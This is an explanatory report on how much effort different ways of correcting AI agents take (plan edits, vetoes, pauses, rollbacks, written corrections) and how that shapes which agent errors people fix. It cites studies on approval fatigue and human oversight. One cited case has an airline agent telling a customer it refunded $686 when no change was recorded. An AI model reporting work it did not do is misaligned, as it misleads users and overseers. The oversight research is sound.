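# How the effort of correcting an AI agent affects which of its errors get fixed

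## Five ways to correct an AI agent and what each costs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a file editor. People use agents to write software, gather information, fill in forms and buy things. The person who hands over a task usually remains answerable for the result, so they need ways to step in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "interruptibility" among its principles and defines it as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with.

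A correction channel is a way for a person to stop, change or reverse what an agent does. The five most common are editing the agent's plan, vetoing a single action, pausing the run, rolling back finished work, and telling the agent in words what is wrong. They require very different amounts of effort. A pause takes one key press, while a useful written correction may take ten minutes of reading and a paragraph of typing. If people tend to use whichever channel takes the least effort, the errors that low-effort channels handle well may get fixed while others remain.

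### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and the software that runs its tools. The person states a goal, and the model turns it into a plan. The software carries out the first action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. This loop repeats until the model treats the task as finished or a person steps in. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes the loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. If asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.

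Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write an agent's run as a sequence *x*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *x*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *x*ₜ, where each *x* is the state of the agent and its surroundings, each *a* is an action and each *o* is the result the agent observes. This notation makes it easier to see how a mistake spreads, because every action starts from a state shaped by earlier actions and results. An agent can read a false statement on a web page, store it in memory as an assumption, and later act on it in a way that changes an outside system. The state includes both the agent's own goal, plan and notes and outside things such as files, accounts and bookings, so a correction to one part may leave the mistake in the other.

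### A trip with two errors

Suppose an office administrator asks an agent to book a work trip to Lisbon for a junior colleague, leaving on 12 May and returning on 15 May. The agent plans to look up the traveller's profile, choose a flight and a hotel, book an airport transfer, pay for everything and send the itinerary. During the lookup, it mistakenly takes the spending limits from the director's profile, so it allows €240 a night for the hotel instead of €120 and applies the director's travel allowance to the flight and transfer. Later, it enters 21 May as the departure date on the airline's form, and the site shows a red warning because the return date is before the departure date.

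The wrong date is a visible error, one that is noticeable without deliberate inspection, for example through a failed test or a plainly wrong screen. The wrong budget is a silent error, one that passes the available checks and is found only by deliberate inspection. The hotel has a room, the card has funds, and the agent's closing summary lists the total as within the limit, which is true for the director. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for programming agents, where visible failures fail the checks that precede a merge and silent defects pass them.

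The two errors also differ in depth. A shallow error is confined to one action or output, and a person can fix it there. Changing 21 to 12 corrects the date. A deep error is in an assumption, requirement or plan that later steps depend on. If the administrator swaps the hotel for a cheaper one, the flight and the transfer are still based on the director's allowance.

A deep error isn't always silent. If the agent had confused the client's Lisbon office with the one in Porto, the error would be deep because the flight, hotel and transfer would all be wrong. But "Porto" would appear at the top of every page, where it would be easy to spot.

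Shallow errors can be silent too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers cases in which an agent queries an outside service and receives a well-formed response with a success code but a wrong number. If that number is the fee for one suitcase, replacing it fixes the error, but only if someone thinks to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives an example in which an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of the change. Only the missing transaction needs repair, but nothing on the customer's screen shows that it is missing.

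An error's visibility and depth can both change. An automatic rule that compared each hotel price with the traveller's own allowance would make the budget error visible without reducing its depth. Depth grows as the run proceeds, because the wrong limit has no consequences until the agent makes a choice based on it.

### Where each channel enters the loop

In a plan edit, the earliest of the five corrections, the person changes or rejects the agent's intended steps before the agent carries them out. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, which presents its plan as a series of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite a step directly or ask for a change in a message, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan. In the paper's example, which is close to the Lisbon trip, an employee who wants a shuttle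 to work uses the plan editor to supply the correct booking link and clarify the pick-up spot.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally explores the files but doesn't edit the source until the user approves a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the plan, send the agent back to planning with instructions, or open the plan in a text editor and change it directly. xAI offers a similar screen, with one key to approve, another to request changes and a third to comment on a selected line. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser-based review layer for terminal agents that shows each step as an editable card. In one demonstration, the user edits a single step to add an instruction to save a model's progress every ten rounds of training.

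To edit a plan well, a person must know how the task should go and notice what the plan gets wrong or leaves out. An edit can fix a deep error before the agent acts on it, but only if the error appears in the plan. The administrator can correct the figure if the Lisbon plan reads "choose a hotel under €240 a night", but not if it reads "choose a hotel within the traveller's budget", because that wording is right and the wrong number is elsewhere.

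A veto comes later, when the agent asks for approval just before an action and the person refuses. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. New interactive sessions, however, now normally start in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead. Magentic-UI decides when to ask based on how hard an action is to reverse. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always brings up a prompt, and scrolling a page never does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether the user needs to see them.

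The person answering the prompt has to judge whether this action is right at this moment. This works well for catching the wrong date, provided the prompt displays it. The budget error is harder to catch because a prompt to book a room at €210 looks normal to anyone who doesn't have the €120 limit in mind. A refusal also rules out only that room. The agent still has the director's limit in its notes, so it may well propose another room at €205. A bare refusal gives the agent no reason, and Zhuang and colleagues make much the same objection to yes-or-no prompts, which they say leave little room for changing the proposal.

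A user can pause an agent while it is working, with or without giving a reason. Pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the tool call in progress, and the agent waits for instructions. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) presents a system of the same name for research tasks, with a pause button that holds back all further calls to the language models until the user resumes the run. The user needs only a suspicion that something is wrong to pause the agent, but has to be watching at the right time.

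Pausing an agent prevents further damage and gives the user a chance to correct the error, but doesn't repair anything by itself. In Magentic-UI, the user can take over the agent's browser, correct the date on the airline's form and hand control back. In ResearStudio, the user can pause the agent, rewrite the plan in its to-do list or edit any code or data file, and then let the run continue. If an administrator had used the pause to correct the stored budget, the file edit would have repaired a deep error.

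In a rollback, the person returns files or other state to an earlier saved point after the agent has acted. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a menu that lists the user's earlier prompts and lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both to their state at any of those prompts. Because each restore point corresponds to a prompt, rolling back an agent that took thirty steps on one prompt returns it to the point before the first step. ResearStudio records successive file changes and lets the user reverse them with one click.

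To roll back an agent's work, a person needs to know roughly when things were still in order; exactly what went wrong matters less. Jambon (1998), in *Taxonomy for Human Error and System Fault Recovery from the Engineering Perspective*, noted the same about the undo command, which does not always require the user to understand the error. A rollback restores only what was saved, so an airline ticket that has been paid for stays paid for. Wang and colleagues also point out that when the fault is in a plan, restoring an earlier state repeats the fault. If the administrator rolls back to the moment before the hotel search, the director's limit is still in the agent's notes and the search goes the same way again.

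Free-text correction is a message in ordinary language that tells the agent what is wrong or what to do instead. The user can send one at any point. In Claude Code, a message typed while the agent is working waits until the current tool calls finish, and the agent reads it before its next step. Free text can correct more than any other channel because the user can name a mistaken assumption: "The limit is €120 a night. You used the director's profile. Check every booking against the right one." But to write that, the user must already have worked out what happened. Claude Code also condenses long conversations into summaries, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in the process. Sending a correction doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so a wrongly booked hotel room stays booked until the agent cancels it.

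### Noticing, expressing and redoing

Jambon split error handling into four tasks: detecting the error, explaining it, planning a recovery and executing the recovery. For agents, the effort can be grouped into three parts. Noticing effort is the time and attention a person needs to find out that an error exists and where it began, which covers Jambon's detection and explanation. Expression effort is the time and attention needed to carry out or state a correction once the person knows the error. Redo effort is the waiting and repeated work that follow.

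Jambon also argued that the effort of recovering from an error includes doing the task properly afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a user of a drawing program wants a circle but forgets to hold the shift key and gets an oval. Undo removes the oval at once, but the user still has to draw the circle. Dragging the oval until it looks nearly round is clumsier but may take less work overall. Rolling back an agent likewise takes a click, plus however long the agent needs to get back to where it was.

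Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks ways of intervening in automated systems on six levels of mental effort. The lowest level is stopping and resuming a process, or rejecting a decision. Next comes taking over by hand or modifying a single decision, followed by changing the data, thresholds or rules the system uses. The upper levels involve experimenting with changes, influencing future cases and managing side effects across several processes. Herrmann derived the order from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it in experiments. Herrmann also assumes that the person has already assessed the situation and decided to intervene, so the ranking mostly concerns expression cost and leaves out the work of discovering the error.

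That omission matters a good deal for agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observe that users must find and define a problem, such as museum tickets selected for the wrong day, before they can correct the agent. The veto in the Lisbon example shows that finding the problem can take much more effort than correcting it. Refusing the €210 room takes a second, but knowing to refuse it can take several minutes. The user has to open the trace (the record of the agent's steps, reasoning and screenshots), find the profile lookup, see whose profile it was and remember what the junior colleague may spend. Frequent prompts may add to the difficulty through approval fatigue, the decline in attention that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives as a drawback of asking users to approve so much.

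The effort of correcting an agent depends on when the person does it. Mozannar and colleagues say that planning together with the agent "front-loads" the effort of interaction, in the hope of saving effort later. The person reads the plan carefully at the start, and a mistake caught there takes almost no work to redo. Waiting makes correction harder and can rule out some ways of correcting altogether. Jambon describes an aircraft crew that forgets to extend the landing gear. For a few minutes the crew can still extend it. Somewhat later they have to abandon the approach and go around, and once the aircraft is on the runway they can no longer recover. The wrong budget is a milder case, which the person can fix early by changing a figure in the plan but later only by paying cancellation fees.

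The table compares the channels. Its effort entries are rough judgements based on how each channel works, and correcting a particular product may take more or less effort.

| Channel | Moment in the loop | What the person must know | Typical effort | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan edit | Before execution | How the task should go, and what the plan gets wrong | Noticing: moderate to high. Expression: moderate. Redo: low | Deep errors that appear in the plan | Assumptions missing from the plan; slips made during execution |
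| Veto | Before one action | Whether this action is right | Noticing: low for visible errors, high for silent ones. Expression: very low. Redo: usually low | One wrong action, before it takes effect | The assumption that produced the action |
| Pause | During execution | That something may be wrong | Noticing: continuous watching. Expression: very low. Redo: low if work resumes from the same point | Nothing alone; it limits damage and allows a takeover or an edit | Effects that have already occurred |
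| Rollback | After actions | When the state was last sound | Noticing: varies with the error. Expression: low. Redo: often high | Unwanted changes to saved files or other saved state | Outside effects; faults that survive in the goal, plan or notes |
| Free text | At any point | What is wrong, and preferably where it began | Noticing: high for deep, silent errors. Expression: moderate to high. Redo: depends on how much work rests on the error | Shallow or deep errors, if the agent applies the message correctly | Errors the person has not noticed; effects that nobody can reverse |

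### How many errors, or which ones

An easy way to correct an agent might change how many errors people fix, which errors they fix, or both. Suppose an administrator fixes four shallow errors and two deep ones in a month of bookings without a veto button, then eight shallow errors and two deep ones in a month with it. Deep errors have fallen from a third of all corrections to a fifth, but the change is a gain because the administrator fixes four more shallow errors and just as many deep ones. If the administrator instead fixed eight shallow errors and only one deep one, the button would have coincided with a loss, perhaps because attention that used to go to the plan went to the prompts. If the administrator fixed eight shallow errors and four deep ones, the time saved on small refusals might have gone into closer reading.

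The concern that easy correction makes oversight shallow is, strictly, a concern about losing that one deep repair. Neither a falling share of deep corrections nor a rising total of corrections shows that this repair has been lost. To test for the loss, a study would have to compare supervisors who face the same errors with and without the easy channel, and count the errors they leave in place as well as those they fix. It would also have to record depth and silence separately, since an administrator who misses the wrong budget may have missed it because the error was silent, however deep it was. A veto button mainly reduces the effort of expressing a correction. Whether it helps when almost all the effort lies in noticing the error depends on how people divide their effort between looking for errors and acting on those they have found.

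## What models of effort predict about which errors get fixed

Several models, some much older than AI agents, describe how people spend small amounts of time and attention. Together they give a rough estimate of the effort each correction channel takes and a rule for when an error is worth looking for. They also show when an easy channel could keep people from making a deep repair.

### Seconds per correction

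*The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) introduced a simple way to predict how long an expert needs to do a task on a given computer. The analyst lists every key press, mouse movement and mental pause, gives each a standard duration and adds them up. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) recommends 0.28 seconds for a typical user's key press, 1.1 seconds for pointing with the mouse, 0.2 seconds for a click and 0.4 seconds for moving a hand between mouse and keyboard. It recommends 1.2 seconds for a routine mental step, such as recalling a name or finding something on the screen.

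The table applies these durations to three corrections. The assumptions are that each line of the plan has 40 characters, one click selects a line, and a 30-word message has 180 characters.

| Correction | What the person does | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | One mental step and one key press | 1.5 seconds |
| Three-line plan edit | For each line: find it, select it, recall the new wording and type it. Then approve the plan | 50 seconds |
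| 30-word message | Click in the message box, type 180 characters with five mental steps along the way, press Enter | 58 seconds |

The message takes almost forty times as long as the veto. A very fast typist could send it in about 30 seconds, but the veto would still be far quicker.

These figures cover only the effort of expressing a correction and leave out the hard thinking behind it. Kieras limits the mental step to routine acts and suggests treating anything harder as already done, as if the results were on a yellow pad in front of the user.

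Kieras also warns that experienced users skip checks that new users make, and sometimes make errors as a result. In one worked example, a new user takes about twice as long as an experienced one to drag a file to the trash. Both make the same hand movements, but the new user goes through five more mental steps, three of which are checks that the last action worked. People who supervise agents every day may also get faster by skipping checks.

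### Small delays change what people do

A gap of nearly a minute would influence most people's choice of channel, but much smaller gaps also affect people's choices. *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims and colleagues, 2006) proposes that when people choose between routines lasting roughly a third of a second to three seconds, they pick the one that gets the job done in the least time. This constraint is "soft" because training or a deliberate plan can override it.

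In one experiment, participants copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks. A grey box covered the pattern, and each of six groups waited a different time for it to open, from zero to 3.2 seconds. People with no wait looked at the pattern 5.6 times per trial, those who waited 0.2 seconds looked 4.8 times, and those who waited longest looked 2.9 times. The groups that waited longer studied the pattern for longer at each look and relied more on memory. This sensitivity probably has a lower limit, since an estimated difference of 46 milliseconds had no significant effect in another experiment in the same study.

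The blocks program made people fix their copy before they could move on. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, studied a task in which people could check their work but often didn't. Seventy-two students programmed a simulated video recorder. One group could see the show's details on the screen throughout. A second had to click on a grey box to see each detail, which took an estimated 1 to 1.5 seconds. A third memorised the details beforehand.

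The second group opened only 1.3 boxes per successful trial, and almost never to check a setting they had just entered. Both groups that could look up the details needed more attempts than the group that had memorised them, even though a quick comparison before finishing would have caught the mistakes and let them leave sooner. In a follow-up, Gray and Fu tracked the eyes of eight people who could see the details all the time. These people looked at the details about four times as often as the clicking group had. But the clicking group did not need significantly more attempts than the group that only had to glance, so the experiments are better evidence that requiring one click reduces checking than that it increases errors.

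In the Lisbon example, the profile the agent used might be one click away in the trace. The hypothesis covers an action as small as that click, but reading the trace for four minutes is far outside its range, and people are more likely to think deliberately about whether to do a task that long.

### When looking pays

A simple calculation shows when a longer inspection is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that the inspected place holds an error, *L* the loss if the error stays, *c* the expression cost and *d* the noticing cost. Everything except *q* is in seconds. A person who doesn't look loses *qL* on average. A person who looks always spends *d* and, if there is an error, also spends *c*, which comes to *d* + *qc* on average. Inspection pays when this is less than *qL*, or, rearranged, when

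*q*(*L* − *c*) > *d*.

The rule assumes that the person finds any error that is there and that the correction works. It also ignores redo cost for now.

The idea goes back at least to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which addresses the reverse question of when software should step in to help a person. Horvitz's LookOut system read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz assigned values to acting and to not acting, both when the user had that goal and when they didn't. Acting is the better choice once the probability passes a threshold, *p\**, at which the two options have equal expected value. If "act" means inspecting and "goal" means that there is an error, the threshold is *d*/(*L* − *c*), the same as in the inspection rule. Horvitz also recommended giving users easy ways to stop the system or reject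 its guesses.

Suppose the wrong date in the Lisbon booking would take the administrator 60 seconds to sort out later. The red warning makes it certain that there is an error, so *q* = 1, and reading it takes 5 seconds. The wrong budget would take 600 seconds to sort out, because the administrator would have to cancel and rebook. The administrator thinks there is a 30% chance of a mistake like that and would need 240 seconds to go through the trace.

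| Error | Expression cost *c* | Noticing cost *d* | Gain from looking, *q*(*L* − *c*) | Worth inspecting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible (wrong date) | 60 | 5 | 0 | No |
| Visible (wrong date) | 2 | 5 | 58 | Yes |
| Silent (wrong budget) | 60 | 240 | 162 | No |
| Silent (wrong budget) | 2 | 240 | 179 | No |
| Silent (wrong budget) | 60 | 120 | 162 | Yes |

Cutting the time it takes to express a correction from 60 seconds to 2 makes the visible error worth fixing, but the silent error still isn't worth looking for. Even if correcting it took no time, the gain from looking would rise to only 180 seconds, less than the 240 needed to notice the error. In general, making corrections easier can't justify an inspection if noticing the error takes longer than *qL*. Halving the noticing time, perhaps with a clearer trace, makes the silent error worth looking for even when the correction takes a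 minute to type.

Saving a second on noticing errors also helps more than saving a second on expressing corrections, because the person has to check for errors at every inspection but has to express a correction only when there is something to correct. With a 30% chance of an error, making a correction one second faster to type saves an average of 0.3 seconds per inspection.

The rule's weak point is that the administrator has to guess *q*, the probability of a silent error. If noticing an error takes 120 seconds and expressing the correction takes 60, inspection is worthwhile when *q* is above 22%. An administrator who guesses 10% when it is really 30% won't inspect, and will probably never find out that the guess was wrong.

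### When attention runs out

In the table, the two-second veto is a pure gain. The administrator starts fixing the date and ignores the budget, as before.

Deep repairs disappear only when attention is limited. If the administrator has a fixed number of seconds for each trip, the choice between checks depends on how much each saves per second of attention, which is *qL*/(*d* + *qc*). With a 60-second correction, fixing the visible error saves 0.9 seconds per second spent, less than the 1.3 saved by reading the clearer trace, where noticing takes 120 seconds. With a two-second veto, fixing the visible error saves 8.6, far more than reading the trace.

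Suppose the administrator has 180 seconds per trip. Without the veto, the administrator spends them on the trace, 120 to read it and 60 to write a correction if needed. With the veto, each visible error takes 7 seconds to see and fix. Two or three such errors would hardly matter, but ten take up 70 seconds and leave 110, which isn't enough to read the trace, so the wrong budget stays.

Making the ten small fixes is the bias itself, but it is the right choice on the administrator's own figures. Those fixes save 600 seconds, while reading the trace first and then fixing as many visible errors as time allowed would save an average of 516. Reading the trace first is better if the silent error, the wrong budget, would waste more than 880 seconds, or just under fifteen minutes. The administrator could easily misjudge this if someone else, such as the junior colleague or the finance department,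 had to deal with most of the consequences.

Approval prompts can cause a clearer loss. Suppose the agent stops for approval 30 times per trip, each prompt takes 5 seconds to read, and one in fifty contains an error. Catching that error saves 60 seconds. Under the inspection rule, no prompt is worth reading, because reading one takes 5 seconds and saves an average of about 1.2. But the agent won't continue until the administrator answers. Reading all 30 takes 150 seconds and saves an average of 36, and it leaves the administrator no time to read the trace, which would have saved an average of 180.

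The administrator could also approve all 30 prompts without reading them. At 1.5 seconds each, that takes 45 seconds and leaves 135 seconds, enough to read the trace. So a person who approves everything may have stopped paying attention, or may be saving their attention for something more useful. The override rate at the prompts (the share of proposed actions the person refuses) would be zero in both cases.

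### The best places to check

The calculations so far treat each check separately, but in a real run mistakes spread and a single check can cover several steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) note that Horvitz's model covers only single decisions, and in *When Should Users Check?* they extend the expected-value approach to whole sequences of actions.

In an initial study, eight people each supervised agents on five tasks, for 40 trials in all. The tasks included booking travel, filling a grocery cart, editing an image and turning invoices into a spreadsheet, and the agents were Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the others. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end. In five trials, participants missed an error. Some of the agents' mistakes were fairly hard to notice, such as a closing summary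 that listed groceries that were not in the cart.

Participants mostly followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps in order to find the first wrong one. They then corrected that step, and the agent redid the work from there. Checking and diagnosing are part of the effort of noticing an error, correcting is the effort of expressing the fix, and the last stage is the effort of redoing the work.

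Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the expected time needed to finish a task correctly. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time from then on is

*T*[*i*, *j*] = *F* + *P* · *V*[*j*] + Σ *E*(*m*) · (*D* + *c* + *R* + *V*[*m* − 1]).

*F* is the time to confirm the result at step *j*, and *P* is the chance that every action since step *i* was right. *V*[*j*], the smallest *T*[*j*, *k*] over all possible next checks *k*, is the expected time from step *j* onwards if the user makes all later checks at the best points. The sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *E*(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at step *m*. If it is, the user spends *D* inspecting steps *i* + 1 to *m* and *c* correcting the error, and the agent spends *R* redoing steps *m* to *j*. The process then resumes from step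 *m* − 1, the last one known to be right.

The formula is recursive because *T* depends on later values of *V*, so the calculation starts at the end of the task and works backwards. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five actions, whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting an action and redoing an action each take one unit of time, and correcting takes none. When only the last action remains, the expected time *V* is 1 for confirming the result, plus a 15% chance of spending 1 on inspecting the action, 1 on redoing it and *V* again on the new attempt. So *V* = 1 + 0.15(2 + *V*), which gives about 1.5 units. That result goes into the calculation for the last two actions, and so on back to the start.

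If no errors turn up, the best schedule is to check after the second action and again after the fifth. The first check covers the two least reliable actions, and the three more reliable ones can then run without a check between them. If the first check finds that only the second action was wrong, the next check should come after the third. With this schedule, checking and repairs take an expected 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking after every action and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

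Checks should be further apart when confirming takes longer, when diagnosing and redoing take less time, or when the agent is more reliable. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each action had a 70% chance of success or less, but only one check, at the end, when the chance was 99%.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules with 48 people, using a simulated agent that made planned mistakes in shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced average completion time by 13.54%, from about 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. Most of the benefit came when errors occurred early, where completion time fell by about 29%. The checks saved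 almost no time when errors occurred in the middle, and they increased completion time by 4.5% when errors occurred late.

This is good evidence that the timing of checks matters, but weaker evidence about the effect of making correction easy. Participants in both conditions corrected an error by clicking a button labelled "Mark as Wrong", which took almost no effort. The planned mistakes were also single wrong actions, such as taking a tomato instead of an onion, which a person could recognise by looking at the right step. The Lisbon budget mistake would be harder to recognise, because the administrator could look at the step where the agent opened the director's profile and see nothing wrong with it.

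The survey is relevant to the guess at *q* because many participants thought shopping was trivial and wanted fewer checks there, although agents often failed at it.

### If people leave some errors alone

Zhou and colleagues leave out the time needed to state a correction when they calculate the best places to check, because they assume the user has to fix every error eventually, whenever the checks happen. In their five-step example, an action with success chance *p* fails an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* times before it succeeds, which adds up to 1.32 corrections for the whole task under any schedule. Under this assumption, making corrections easier or harder to state changes the total time by the same amount for every schedule, so it doesn't change where users should check.

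People supervising real agents can leave an error uncorrected, either knowingly or because they never looked. To allow for that, suppose that an uncorrected error in the last action of the five-step example causes a loss of 15 units. Skipping the check then loses an average of 0.15 × 15, or 2.25 units. If a correction takes 1 unit, checking the action and repairing any error takes an average of 1.7 units, so the check is worthwhile. If a correction takes 10 units, the average rises to 3.3 and skipping the check is better. When errors can be left uncorrected, the effort of expressing a correction therefore affects where people should look, as it does in the inspection rule.

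The time needed to redo work also affects which errors get fixed, and it is longest for early errors. In the 16-step image-editing simulation, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10. Suppose the user checks only at the end. If the error is in the last step, the user inspects all 16 steps and the agent redoes one, which takes 58 seconds. If the error is in the first step, the user inspects only that step but the agent has to redo all 16, which takes 163 seconds. A user who would rather live with an error than spend more than 100 seconds on it would fix errors from step 10 onwards and leave the earlier ones, even though those affect more of the work. An additional check after step 8 would cut the time to fix a first-step error to 83 seconds, and the user would fix it.

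So checking late can favour fixing shallow errors even if every correction takes a single click. But part of the burden of redoing work is just waiting for the agent, whose own work took up 78% of the total time in the test with 48 people. Someone with other things to do might not mind the wait, so redoing work probably matters less to people short of attention than to people short of time.

### Predictions to test

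If people behave roughly as the inspection rule recommends, making corrections easier to express should lead them to fix more visible errors but find about the same number of silent ones. Making errors easier to notice should help them find more silent errors, even if each correction still takes a minute to write. Studies that compare silent and visible defects in agents' work can show how much less often people notice the silent ones before either change is made.

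The budget argument also implies that an easy channel should reduce deep repairs only when attention is scarce. The loss should be greatest when there are many small things to fix or approve, and should shrink or disappear when people have more time. An experiment that gave everyone plenty of time could therefore miss the effect. People should also leave more early errors in place when fixing them means repeating a lot of work. Older experiments on the effort of recovering from errors are relevant to this last prediction.

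A rival explanation is that the number of decisions matters more than the effort each one takes. Thirty prompts that each take 5 seconds to read and 1.5 to answer require 195 seconds in total, the same as three decisions that each take 5 seconds to read and a minute to answer in writing. Under the budget argument, both would leave the same amount of attention for reading the trace. If approval fatigue is the main problem, the thirty prompts should do more harm, because people would read the later ones less carefully and might have less patience for the trace afterwards. In that case, making each veto quicker would help little, and the agent would have to ask less often.

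## Experiments that compare ways of supervising agents

Since 2024, several teams have run experiments that come fairly close to testing these predictions directly. However, most compare stages of the work or whole interfaces, and few count the errors that people left uncorrected.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest experiment concerns the veto. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked in an environment that existed only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

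The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but so could differences between testers. Someone who reads every command carefully gets through fewer prompts in an hour, so the testers who reached 50 may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody can compare how the same person responded to dangerous commands early and late in a session.

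Refusing a command takes about as much effort as approving it, so the effort of expressing a correction can't explain why 86% of the commands got through. The testers only had to read the prompt, which takes a few seconds, but the inspection rule predicts that people will skip even that when almost every prompt is harmless.

The test environment probably made reading seem even less worthwhile. It was disposable and the testers had no files of their own to lose, so approving a destructive command may have been quite reasonable. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to look. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, and they had not spent months approving the same agent's harmless commands. The true rate for developers in their own projects could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The experiment is much better evidence that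 a quick veto doesn't by itself get people to read.

The comparison with the classifier also calls for caution, because Anthropic makes the classifier and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment. Every planted error was also shallow, since refusing one command fixed it completely. The experiment included no faulty plans, so it can't show whether the prompts used up attention that testers would otherwise have given to them.

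### Approving a plan or watching the steps

A person who reviews an agent's plan sees different errors from one who reviews its individual actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was engaged. Agents took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success in correcting such actions to the same degree once the actions were visible. Participants' accounts suggest one reason is that stepping in depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

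This success rate is hard to interpret because it covers only the actions that occurred and became visible, and the strategy influences which actions those are. Suppose that without a plan the agent takes 40 problematic actions, 30 obvious and 10 subtle, and that people correct 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. They correct 26 of the 40, or 65%. If reviewing a plan prevents 25 of the obvious actions and none of the subtle ones, people correcting at the same rates fix 6 of the remaining 15, or 40%.

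Their success rate has fallen sharply, although they are just as good as before at correcting each kind of action. The number of actions left uncorrected has also fallen, from 14 to 9. If the plan had prevented mostly subtle actions, the success rate would have risen, which would have been just as misleading. The finding that plans reduce people's exposure to problematic actions is therefore more reliable than any conclusion about how well people correct them. Counting all the problematic actions that remain at the end of a task, including those nobody saw, would avoid this problem.

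In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) assigned 248 people from an online platform to four groups to separate involvement in planning from involvement in execution. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could step in while the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Its initial plan was correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

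People allowed to edit the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. People allowed to step in during execution saw each proposed action before it ran. They could accept it, send written feedback, or override it by choosing another action and filling in the details by hand.

In one task, the user wanted to buy €10,000 with dollars and sell $5,000 for euros. The agent's plan put both transactions in a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it would skip one of them. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, not even the 64 people who could override any action. They could change an action but couldn't add the missing one. Among people who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% got the right result.

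In another task, which involved a trip to Japan, the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Of the people who could step in during execution, 22% to 23% got the right result, compared with 3% to 6% of those who couldn't. Editing the plan made no real difference.

The currency task shows that users can't fix some deep errors through a channel that handles only single actions, however little effort it takes to use. But most people who could edit the plan, which was the right channel, also left the error in place. About nine in ten of them ended up with a wrong result, even though He and colleagues had explained the rule of one action per step in a tutorial.

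Editing a correct plan could also make the result worse. In one task, the agent had to set a weekly alarm and move one day's alarm to the evening, and its plan was correct from the start. When people could not step in later, those who could edit the plan got the right result 75% of the time, compared with 95% for those who had to accept it. When they could step in later, the figures were 82% and 89%. Across all six tasks, plan editing slightly lowered average plan quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. The share of correct results ranged from 47% for people who could only edit the plan to 56% for people who could step in at both stages, but involvement in planning had no significant effect on the overall result.

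Editing plans didn't make people better at judging them either. He and colleagues counted a person's trust as well calibrated if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. At least 75% of every group met this standard on tasks where the initial plan was correct, but no more than 27% of any group did where it was flawed. Most people therefore trusted the plan whether or not it was correct. One participant said they had mostly left the plans alone because the plans looked fine.

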